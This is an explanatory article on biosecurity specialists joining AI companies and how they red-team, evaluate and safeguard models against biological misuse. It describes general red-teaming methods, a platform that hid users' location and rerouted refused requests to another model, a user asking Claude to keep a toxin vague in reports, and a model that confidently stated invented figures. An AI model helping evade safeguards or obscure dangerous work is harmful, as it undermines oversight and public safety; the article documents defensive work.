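# The movement of biosecurity professionals into AI companies and government AI institutes

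## What is a biosecurity professional, and how many are there?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have hired life scientists and biosecurity policy staff to judge whether a model could help someone cause a biological catastrophe. Government bodies that test AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have recruited from the same group. Many of the recruits came from a small field of university centres, nonprofits and government offices. Their move may have built expertise that others can use, taken people from work that still needed them, or both.

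Nobody appears to have done a full count of these moves. Any count depends on who is considered a biosecurity professional, and available figures for the size of that group range from about 160 people worldwide to many thousands.

### The field and its neighbours

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and respond to the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous biological agents. A biosecurity professional is a life scientist or policy specialist, in any sector, whose main job is or was that work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, employs some of these professionals. According to NTI's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, its biology programme works with governments and companies to reduce the risks from new biotechnology. An analyst there might spend a year studying how firms that sell made-to-order DNA should check their customers.

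Biosafety is more local, covering the practices, equipment and containment that protect laboratory workers and their surroundings from accidental exposure to pathogens and toxins. Tran (2025), in *Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals*, lists a biosafety officer's duties as assessing risks, training researchers, surveying laboratories, managing biological waste and responding to spills. American rules have added security work to the job. Regulations from 2002 on the most dangerous pathogens introduced inventories and background checks, and policies from 2014, 2017 and 2024 on research that others could misuse gave biosafety officers a role in identifying and overseeing that research. A biosafety officer may spend a few hours a week on biosecurity without thinking of it as a career.

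Biodefence is the national-security side of biosecurity. It involves working out what an enemy could do with a pathogen and developing vaccines, drugs and detectors against it. A virologist who tests an Ebola vaccine at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases works in biodefence. According to *Biodefense Workforce*, the Department of Defense was mainly responsible for this work in the United States before 2001, and many of the people doing it came from the military, public policy or nuclear arms control. Civilian life scientists generally had no training in biological arms control, and many did not know the biodefence programmes existed.

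Public health protects whole populations from disease of any origin. An epidemiologist in a city health department who traces a salmonella outbreak to a restaurant works in public health, and would trace it in much the same way if someone had put the bacteria there on purpose.

Within biosecurity, a smaller group works on catastrophic biological risk, the risk of an event severe enough to threaten society as a whole. The threshold is a matter of judgement. In *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, written in 2020 for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Gregory Lewis suggested the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough marker. COVID-19 falls far short of that, and so does antibiotic resistance, for which he cited a worst-case model of 100 million deaths over 35 years. Lewis called his threshold guesswork and highly controversial, and most people in public health would find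 it a strange place to draw a line. But it matters here because the people who worry about AI and biology mostly have events above it in mind.

### Where specialists worked before the AI companies came

The best public record of where biosecurity professionals work comes from the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative, a fellowship that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security runs for people early in their careers. In December 2023, when AI companies had only begun to recruit from the field, the centre chose thirty fellows for the following year. Its announcement, *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2023), gives each fellow's affiliation. Eleven were at universities. Five worked for US federal bodies: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Air Force, a homeland security office for weapons of mass destruction, the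 agency that buys emergency vaccines and drugs, and a national commission on biotechnology. Three were at consultancies, including Gryphon Scientific, a small firm specialising in biological risk. The rest came from think tanks such as RAND and Chatham House, the World Health Organization, the European Commission, and a handful of nonprofits and start-ups.

The list is not a random sample, because the selection committee picks people whose careers are rising and admits applicants from nearly every country. Still, it is consistent with other evidence about the field. Some fellows in the two later classes came from military and national laboratories, including the Army institute and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. None of the 86 fellows across all three classes listed an AI company as their employer, but one, in the centre's January 2025 announcement, came from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the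 AI Security Institute).

These workplaces were small. The Johns Hopkins centre opened in 1998 and ran on $5.3 million a year in 2017, though its largest private funder considered it the leading American think tank on the subject. It was best known for policy reports and table-top exercises, such as Atlantic Storm in 2005, in which former senior officials played heads of state during a smallpox attack. NTI's biology programme did similar policy work with a more international focus. University groups at Cambridge, Oxford, MIT and Georgetown specialised in different parts of the subject.

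People in the field also tended to know one another. Görlitz, Grimm and colleagues' *Map of the biosecurity landscape* (2023) is a shared list of the field's organisations, drawn up by volunteers. The first five contributors listed were all Johns Hopkins fellows in the classes of 2024 to 2026.

### Who paid for it

Government money built the American part of the field. Government interest in biological threats surged after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, but had ebbed by the mid-2010s. Claire Zabel worked at Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area* (Zabel, 2017) is a talk she gave to effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. She said the field had long lacked funding, many people had left it, and young people struggled to get in.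 She also thought the scarcity had shaped what specialists were willing to discuss. Researchers kept to small outbreaks because these are common and funders see their relevance. Until shortly before her talk, discussing events with more than a million deaths had been close to taboo.

The same decline nearly ended the Johns Hopkins fellowship. The Defense Department had paid for its first five years but did not plan to renew the funding, for reasons unrelated to the programme's quality. In October 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $2.7 million over three years. It reasoned in *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* that the field had few people and little money, and that a shortage of experts would limit any attempt to expand it.

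Three months later, the centre itself received a much larger grant of $16 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) gives a rough yearly breakdown. About $1.5 million would free staff from contract work they thought less important. Between $1 million and $1.3 million would pay for new hires, and a similar sum would replace money from the centre's previous host institution. Most of the remainder would cover direct project costs. Open Philanthropy expected the centre's annual budget to rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million, and hoped that relying less on federal contracts would free its staff to give more candid advice.

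Jaime Yassif, a biophysicist who had worked at the Defense Department, was the programme officer behind both grants. She had been a Johns Hopkins fellow in 2012, when the Pentagon was funding the fellowship. According to her NTI staff biography, *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD*, she recommended and managed approximately $40 million in biosecurity grants. They supported new programmes at several think tanks, training for future leaders, work in China and India, an index that scores countries on their readiness for epidemics, and Clade X, another table-top exercise. The biography also credits the grants with having "rebuilt the field", as does *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D*, which accompanied her testimony to Congress in 2021. Both biographies come from her own side, so this is not an independent assessment. If the two grants to Johns Hopkins are both in the $40 million, one centre received nearly half of it.

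Open Philanthropy kept funding the Johns Hopkins centre after Yassif moved to NTI. Her successor, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, led the work on a 2019 grant that gave the centre another $20.2 million, this time including the fellowship, and a further $10 million followed in 2023. The centre became less dependent on Washington but heavily dependent on one philanthropic funder. Open Philanthropy was also a major backer of AI safety research, so the same funder was supporting both fields well before any AI company hired a virologist.

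The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington nonprofit, provided the second training route through its Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.05 million for the council over two years, partly to expand the fellowship, and in 2022 it added $2.9 million. Open Philanthropy's *Council on Strategic Risks Biosecurity Fellowships, Policy and General Operations* describes a third grant of $6.53 million over three years.

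*The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula* names only two professional fellowships open to people with established careers, and notes that both drew on applicants who were already interested in biosecurity. Most students who learn the tools of biotechnology may never take a course on how someone could misuse them.

Neither fellowship is a degree. The Johns Hopkins programme is part-time and consists of three workshops of several days each, some further meetings, and introductions to senior people. Its main benefit is a network, which now has more than 330 alumni, and the alumni lists are a good place to start for finding out where AI companies got their biologists. Demand for places grew quickly. The centre's 2018 announcement reported more than 120 applicants for 28 places, and its 2022 announcement reported 228 for 30, in the year it opened the programme to nearly all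 countries. About 350 people applied for the class of 2024, and about 270 applied for 25 places in the class of 2026, according to the centre's December 2025 announcement. With nine in ten applicants turned away, the field has plenty of interested people. If anything, it lacks experienced people and the jobs to train them in.

### The narrow pool and the broad one

People in the field now repeat a figure of about 160 biosecurity professionals. It comes from Chris Bakerlee, who works on Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, and dates from 2026. Recruiters began using it at once. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* (2026) quotes it and adds that perhaps fewer than 30 of those people work on physical defences that protect against any pathogen, such as respirators, clean indoor air and early detection.

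Bakerlee counted people anywhere in the world whose full-time job is to reduce existential risk from biology, which he treats, for practical purposes, as the risk of everyone dying. He excluded people whose work helps somewhat but does not aim directly at the problem, which rules out nearly all of public health and most of biodefence. He included staff of organisations devoted to the problem, even if they personally care more about ordinary epidemics. He called this a rough count, and it is one person's tally. He knows the field well because his employer funds much of it. He was also arguing for more people to join, as were the recruiters who quoted him.

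The total depends on how borderline cases are counted. Under its 2017 grant, the Johns Hopkins centre planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on catastrophic risks and the rest on general health security. Bakerlee's rule would exclude most of its staff if read strictly and include all of them if read generously. The centre is large enough by the field's standards for this choice to noticeably change the total.

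AI companies are even harder to classify, and Bakerlee did not say how he treated them. A biologist at an AI company who works full time on keeping a model from helping with a pathogen would seem to pass his test, but a colleague who splits the week between biological, chemical and cyber risks would fail it. Nobody would qualify just by working at an AI company, because such a company is not "squarely" devoted to biological risk. This ambiguity affects any argument about a drain of talent. If the 160 includes company staff, a specialist who leaves a think tank for an AI company doesn't change the total. If it excludes them, each such move shrinks the field by one, and thirty moves would be a large loss.

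Recent funding is another reason for caution about the count of 160 people. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports biosecurity grants of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The last figure is over $900,000 for each of the 160 people. Some of that will go on equipment and multi-year commitments, but some must also pay people whom Bakerlee's definition excludes.

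The broad pool includes people in federal biodefence, public health work on epidemics and laboratory biosafety. No one seems to have a headcount for it. 80,000 Hours' *Biorisk research, strategy, and policy* says only that "many thousands of people" work on pandemics in general. Spending is better documented, though the totals vary with the label used. Lewis put planned US biosecurity spending in 2019 at around $3 billion. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* estimates US biodefence spending at $17 billion that year and $27 billion in 2026, and worldwide spending on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks at about $130 billion a year. Most of the gap between $3 billion and $17 billion presumably comes from which programmes each total includes. Budgets are a poor guide to staff numbers, especially since the recent federal job losses.

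Tran analysed surveys of one part of this broad pool, people in the United States whose jobs include responsibility for biosafety. In 2024, 520 of them responded. The survey was voluntary and went to members of a professional association and contacts at institutional biosafety committees, so the true number is at least 520. More than half of the respondents worked at universities, about a sixth worked in government, and half held doctorates. The share under 40 fell from 27 per cent in 2013 to 17 per cent in 2024.

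Most respondents also did other work. In 2023, 39 per cent of the 409 respondents spent a quarter or less of their time on biosafety, and only 34 per cent, at most about 140 people, spent more than three quarters. That is nearly Bakerlee's figure of 160 for the entire world, from a single voluntary survey of one occupation in one country. Even if the true number is twice 160, the narrow pool is tiny beside the broad one. But the broad pool could not simply replenish the narrow one, since a biosafety officer who knows containment rules thoroughly may never have thought about how a terrorist would acquire a virus.

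### Four terms from the testing of AI models

That last kind of thinking is called threat modelling, which means describing who might cause harm, by what steps, and which of those steps are hardest for them. It is the oldest of the skills that specialists brought to AI work, since the Defense Department was studying biological threats this way before 2001. It has never produced much agreement. In a study the Johns Hopkins centre published in 2015, experts differed considerably on how likely a biological attack was. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's views in between.

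The other three terms describe ways of testing AI models. In red teaming, experts probe a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before others find them. An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do, often with human experts' scores for comparison. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using the model and a control group using only the internet. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* quotes a 2.53-fold uplift on the trial's scoring scale. The trial measured planning, not the laboratory work needed to carry out a plan.

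## What do AI companies need biosecurity specialists for?

AI companies need people who can tell whether what a model has written about biology is correct and whether it would help someone do harm. Most of their engineers can't judge either. In 2023 the companies paid outside experts to make these judgments. By 2026 they were also hiring biologists, for work that ranges from describing possible attackers to reading the messages of customers who look suspicious. Most public information about this work comes from the companies, especially Anthropic.

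### Expertise by the hour

Gryphon Scientific, a small biological risk consultancy, began testing language models for their developers in February 2023. Casagrande (2023) told a US Senate forum that December, in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, that Anthropic had approached the firm. Gryphon's testers had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology. They wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon, and asked the model each one at least ten times because its answers could vary.

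The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. One tester, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic, judged the model's help with common laboratory problems to be as good as a postdoctoral researcher's. An engineer could have measured how often the answers agreed with one another, but measuring how often they were right required a specialist.

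Gryphon and the developers then asked more than a dozen of the questions 10,000 times, using versions that simulated the models as they were several months or a year earlier. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that a study done a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and one done a year later might find models that could truly help an attacker.

Casagrande acknowledged that a model could answer the questions accurately and still be no more useful than a search engine or a library. To test this, the think tank RAND and Gryphon ran an experiment in which several teams planned an attack on paper, some with a model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan but no better on the science. Few teams took part, and Casagrande called the result preliminary.

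Anthropic's own account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), covers the same months, so Gryphon's staff were presumably among the experts it mentions. The company reported spending more than 150 hours (about four weeks of full-time work for one person) over six months with biosecurity experts, who probed its model through a private interface without the usual monitoring. In most areas the model rarely produced expert-level answers, but in some it did so often, and larger models did better. Anthropic thought the model's help to an attacker was probably small but growing, and worried that the risk could become real within two to three years. It also found that automatic filters and changes to training reduced harmful answers, and announced that it was building its own team.

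### What the job advertisements asked for

In an undated advertisement, Anthropic sought a *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)* who could ideally start by May 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The scientist would describe how attacks might happen, decide what level of model ability should cause concern, design tests and brief policymakers. Anthropic wanted someone with an advanced degree in biology or significant experience of biology research, who could also write clean Python code. It did not require a background in biosecurity, and said it would also consider machine-learning researchers and people from drug discovery.

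By July 2026 the work also included helping to build safeguards. Anthropic (2026) advertised for a biological scientist on its Safeguards team, with a top salary of $405,000. The scientist would still test new models, but would also help write the training data for filters, study real traffic to find gaps in the filters, and try to break them. Candidates needed a doctorate in the life sciences or equivalent experience, programming skills, and familiarity with the rules on dangerous pathogens and on research that others could misuse.

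OpenAI wanted a more specialised background for its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, asking in an undated advertisement for at least eight years of technical CBRN experience. The specialist would join the team that investigates abuse of OpenAI's products and work with the company's preparedness team, which measures severe risks from its models and sets the safeguards they require. The specialist would lead biological red teaming and run a bounty programme that rewards outside researchers for finding weaknesses, judging the biological severity of each submission before OpenAI paid for it.

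These requirements matter when counting the people who left biosecurity. A candidate with eight years of CBRN experience probably comes from a defence laboratory, a government office or a specialist consultancy. Anthropic's posts could go to a molecular biologist who had never worked on biosecurity, and the company would then gain a biosecurity specialist without anyone leaving the field. An advertisement describes the candidate a company wanted, who may differ from the person it hired.

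### Describing the attacker

Anthropic's June 2026 release of a single model in two forms can show how the work fits together. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that block help on sensitive topics, while Claude Mythos 5 was for a small number of vetted partners and had some of those filters removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document that companies issue with a new model to describe its abilities and risks, reports the tests. Anthropic has since released versions 5.1 and 5.2, but the June release is a more useful example because Anthropic described its decision about biology then as much less clear than earlier ones.

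The work starts with the threat model. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, each with a capability threshold. A model crosses the first threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the second if it can take the place of one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would normally have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

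Biologists can help AI companies judge which information is dangerous because they know which steps stop people. In the 2023 project, Anthropic's experts began by working out what kinds of information are dangerous, how someone would have to combine them, and how accurate they would have to be. Doing harm usually takes many accurate pieces of information in sequence, so a dull answer about a difficult step, which an engineer searching for alarming words would miss, may matter much more than an alarming one.

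Specialists also widen the range of risks that companies consider. In workshops for Anthropic, Gryphon asked more than 20 biosecurity experts which kinds of misuse were most dangerous and what knowledge barriers currently prevent them. Besides weapons, their list included crippling the biotechnology industry and reconstructing passages removed from sensitive scientific documents.

Threat models still rely partly on guesswork. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it had shaped its threat model with experts on bioweapons and bioterrorism, but that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. Company biologists also know more about laboratory work than about hostile groups, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that governments know more about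 such groups' plans and intentions. In the same article, Anthropic explained that companies with general-purpose products focus so much on biology because a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and because falling prices for made-to-order DNA and standard equipment have removed some of the practical obstacles.

### Building the tests

Specialists then write tests for the difficult steps identified in the threat model. For known weapons, Anthropic used three automated tests on Mythos 5. The first was a pair of long exercises in planning virology work, developed with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science. The second was a multiple-choice exam on practical virology that included images. The third tested whether a model could design DNA that would get past the checks suppliers run on orders.

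Biologists write the questions and marking schemes for exams that test AI models, and they also sit the exams to provide a baseline for the models' scores. On the virology exam, experts answering questions in their own specialities averaged about 22 per cent, while Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent. Claude models had passed the expert average by September 2025, so by the June release the exam could no longer distinguish a worrying model from a safe one.

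AI companies also need specialists to judge what a test score shows about how dangerous a model is. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of the two long exercises, below two earlier models and below the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Anthropic concluded that the model's abilities had not really declined, because its answers were shorter and skipped small steps for which the marking scheme gives credit. Reaching that conclusion requires knowing whether a competent virologist would need the missing steps spelled out.

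Mythos 5 produced designs that met the DNA test's standard for two of ten pathogens, but nobody built them, and the test's automatic marking can fail designs that might work and pass ones that would not. By September 2026 Anthropic was planning to retire the test because, according to the system card for Mythos 5.1, it increasingly doubted whether a good score meant that a design was biologically viable.

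A company cannot safely test whether a model can invent new weapons by asking it to make one and checking whether it works. Anthropic instead used harmless tasks that need similar skills, working with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that works on delivering gene therapies. In one task, Mythos 5 received measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicted the scores of others and designed new ones. Dyno had given this challenge to 57 people from the top of the American job market since 2018. Mythos 5's predictions beat the 90th-percentile human score, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best human. In the other task, the model predicted whether altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly, and did better than every other model in the comparison. The results were unpublished, so no model could have memorised them.

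Choosing such a stand-in takes biological judgement because the task has to be safe but still depend on the skill that would matter in a weapons programme. Anthropic described both tasks as early indicators that are necessary but insufficient. A model with the best score might still be unable to help with the many other steps.

### Letting experts probe the model

In red teaming, an expert can follow up on an answer, challenge it and change direction, while an automated test covers only what its designers anticipated. Anthropic used its own panel of specialists and an outside panel from Deloitte to red-team Mythos 5. The panels generally worked with an earlier version of the model from which Anthropic had removed the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what it could do.

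The biologists found that the model made expert research faster and broader, and two rated it at least comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. They also found that it tended to propose complicated designs when simpler ones were more likely to work, at first offered optimistic plans that it withdrew when questioned, and occasionally made errors that would have ruined the whole effort. The chemists reported that the model's figures were worded just as confidently when it had made them up as when it had looked them up, so the only way to tell was to work them out again.

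The Deloitte panel found that when requests contained scientific flaws, the model often noticed them but carried out the request anyway. This observation required training in biology, because a tester has to write a plausible mistake and then recognise whether the model has understood it.

Expert ratings are less precise than they may look. For version 5.1, Anthropic published the scale its panels use to rate how much the model helped. It runs from 0, for no help beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could offer. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring subjects. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. With panels this small, the choice of experts can change the result.

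OpenAI observed in 2025 that most people who are good at breaking through a model's safeguards cannot judge whether the biology they extract is harmful, and that most biologists have little experience breaking through safeguards. For its most sophisticated tests, it combined the two groups in teams.

### Measuring what the model adds

Red teaming shows what an expert can get out of a model, while uplift trials measure how much the model would help an attacker. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trial, participants had up to two days to write weapon-acquisition plans, which biodefence experts marked against a detailed scheme. Marking required expertise because a fluent, well-organised plan can still fail completely at one step. In an earlier trial, according to Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk*, novices got some help from the company's most recent model at that time, but even the best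 plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in reality. In the Opus 4 trial, plans written with the model had substantially fewer critical failures than those written with only the internet.

There was much less evidence from the laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small trial of basic laboratory tasks with eight people, some of whom could use Claude, and found no sign that the model helped. The company was surprised by how well everyone did, including people with only the internet. This suggested that practical experience might be less of a barrier than many specialists believed, but the trial was too small and its tasks too simple to settle the question. In September 2025 Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

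For Mythos 5, Anthropic formed five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, and asked them to construct catastrophic scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but reviewers tested every plan and found critical gaps in each. The system card lists an internet-only group for a similar trial with chemists, but none for this one. The biological result is therefore the teams' own estimate of how much the model helped, which is weaker evidence than the comparison Anthropic made for Claude Opus 4.

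In one exercise, three specialists in plant disease and three other biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Independent experts marked the plans and estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

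That reading goes somewhat beyond what the design supports. Every team had the model, so nobody measured how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. There were also only six teams. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for version 5.1, with two specialist and three non-specialist teams, the specialists did slightly better, though the markers could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. The specialists' remaining advantage was in small technical points. For example, they noticed that several of the proposed resistance genes interfered with one another, which the model had not mentioned.

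### Deciding whether a model has crossed the line

Specialists assemble this evidence, but others make the final decision. At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership, and a board committee oversees the result.

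Anthropic set the pattern in May 2025, when it activated its stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, for the first time with Claude Opus 4. They include filters that block a narrow class of dangerous biological information, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help a novice, but its *System card* (2025) recorded that the company could no longer rule this out. It chose to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

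A year later Anthropic treated Mythos 5 the same way for known weapons, with little hesitation. The decision was harder for new weapons. Results from the crop exercise and the virus-shell task suggested that the model had crossed the threshold, and several red teamers said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. But the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to go along with a user's plan instead of questioning it. Nobody had tested its designs in a laboratory. Anthropic also argued that models usually do worse in real work than in tests, and that users still need considerable expertise to get the best science out of them.

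Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for new weapons, but it added new safeguards anyway. It judged the risk of catastrophe from such weapons to be low but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty. It also thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

Acting before a threshold is clearly crossed is cautious, but it makes the threshold harder for outsiders to interpret. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points to the same gap in 2025 and 2026 and argues for graded warnings between the existing levels. The reviewer in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* is harsher, saying the checks for new weapons have become "largely vibe checks" because models now score so highly on the formal tests. The criticism has some merit, because once a model has outscored the experts on an exam, the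 company has to rely on what experts think after hours of working with it. That makes specialists more valuable to the company and the decision harder for outsiders to check.

### Drawing the line in the safeguards

Someone then has to turn the decision into rules that a computer can apply. Anthropic's main tool is the classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and intervenes when it detects a forbidden topic. The engineers who train it need a description of what to forbid, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The constitution contains rules that separate permitted from blocked content, and the company uses them to produce the training examples.

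These rules are hard to write because legitimate biology often involves dangerous pathogens and toxins. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A filter that blocked every mention of a dangerous virus would stop doctors and students, while one that looked for hostile language would miss an attacker who wrote like a scientist. Only someone who knows what ordinary research looks like can tell when a request falls outside it.

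According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company's earlier, narrow filter was no longer enough for Fable 5, partly because it now worried about well-funded attackers as well as novices. Anthropic therefore launched the model with nearly all biology and chemistry blocked, and sent those requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Deciding more carefully what to block would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

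Two months later, Anthropic had rewritten the rules with comments from internal and external experts, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, the change cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Patients could ask about their laboratory results again, but virology, toxicology and molecular design were still off limits, so Fable 5 remained unusable for much professional biology. Anthropic planned to give vetted researchers access to a less restricted version.

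OpenAI also uses biologists to decide how much detail its models should give on sensitive topics. It hired people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology to help create and check the data for its safety tests. Its models explain these topics to the public in general terms but withhold the step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting that a novice would need. Some answers clearly belong in one category or the other, but classifying the rest requires knowing what a beginner would find difficult.

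### Reviewing suspicious accounts

The remaining work begins after release, when customers start asking questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. None involved Fable or Mythos. The company withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and did not claim that any of them intended harm.

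The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Similar research can help develop vaccines, but Anthropic was worried because the applicants appeared to be civilians and planned to do this work at a military research institute. Investigators then found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform disguised their location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and its developers had arranged for requests that Claude refused to go to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed governments and the other AI companies affected, but the operator was back within days.

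In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because of filters on Anthropic's stronger models, the researcher could use only two of its weakest. Anthropic's reviewers read the exchanges and estimated that Claude had given mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. Specialists make the same judgement about uplift before a release, but here they based it on what a real user had done.

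The filters did much less in the other three cases. One customer of an account reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. Anthropic had released that model under its stricter protections, but the proposal concerned weakening the virus, so the classifier let it through. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely in the context of drug development. The classifier, designed to stop novices from making known weapons, let most of this work through. One of the two told Claude to keep the identity of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports.

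Much of the investigation was ordinary security work, since engineers can trace disguised connections and link accounts to one another without knowing any biology. A specialist has to judge whether a research proposal is routine and whether its description hides its likely use. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in hostile states, it found roughly 35 separate research efforts to sort through, most of them ordinary civilian science.

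Anthropic did not always need to settle the biological question before acting. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases because the users were in countries where it does not offer its service. Of the chikungunya case, Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

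Anthropic also asked outside specialists to read the findings before publication. One was Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who is now at the Council on Strategic Risks, the nonprofit that runs the Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons. Weber told the newspaper that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His claim went further than Anthropic's, which had not concluded that any of the five was developing a weapon.

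## Who has moved to AI companies, and by what routes?

AI companies publish a lot about their biologists' work but very little about who they are. Most of the available names come from author lists, speakers' profiles and committee biographies, which are enough to show how specialists reach the companies. Some join the staff, some advise a company while working elsewhere, and some work for consultancies that the companies pay. One of those consultancies got a new owner in 2024, and its staff moved with it. Fellowships usually come earlier in a career and can lead to any of these arrangements.

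### Joining the staff

Anjali Gopal's career is the clearest public example of a move from the small biosecurity field to an AI company. According to *Ms Anjali Gopal*, a profile from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, she has a doctorate in bioengineering from Berkeley and held both of the field's professional fellowships, at the Johns Hopkins centre and the Council on Strategic Risks. Her earlier work was on physical defences. At the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, she studied how to decontaminate protective equipment with ultraviolet light so that it could be reused. She also worked on detecting new pathogens early by sequencing wastewater, either as a research scientist at MIT or shortly before becoming one.

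Gopal's work shifted to AI before she changed employers. In *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities* (2024), Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan advised the US standards agency NIST on behalf of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit tied to Kevin Esvelt's research group at MIT. They explained that SecureBio had enlarged its technical team because AI had advanced so quickly over the previous year. All three signed with their MIT titles, so a count of specialists by employer that February would have listed Gopal under universities, though she was already working on AI for SecureBio.

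Much of the letter's advice matches what the companies now do. It recommended multiple-choice exams, open questions marked by a second model, and practical tasks such as designing the short DNA fragments used to copy DNA in the laboratory. It advised that red teams include beginners as well as experts, because beginners may not know what to ask or notice when the model is wrong. It also recommended testing each model with and without its safeguards. Anthropic's panels later tested Mythos 5 with its refusals removed, though nothing public connects that choice to the letter. The three authors thought that the models of early 2024 did not seem to add much to biological risk, and they worried mainly about how fast models were improving.

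By August 2025 Gopal was working with Anthropic. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study on the company's research blog, lists her among its eleven authors and refers to "our models". The study gives no job titles or starting dates, but it is good evidence of where she went, and it places the move within the eighteen months after the SecureBio letter.

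The study also used a test that Gopal had helped create outside the company. The team removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from a model's training text, trained the model from scratch, and compared it with one trained on the full text. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks*, a list of the nonprofit's publications, includes the 2024 paper that introduced WMDP, with Gopal among its authors. Filtering cut the model's score from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance, with no significant loss on the tests of ordinary ability.

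Samantha Arnett came to OpenAI from national-security posts in government, according to her committee member biography in the National Academies' *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*. At OpenAI she leads investigations into possible misuse of AI for CBRN threats. She previously held senior posts at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, on the National Security Council staff, at Special Operations Command and at the State Department. In government she led teams that assessed weapons threats and managed programmes to reduce them. She has a doctorate in bio-organic chemistry and did postdoctoral work in immunology.

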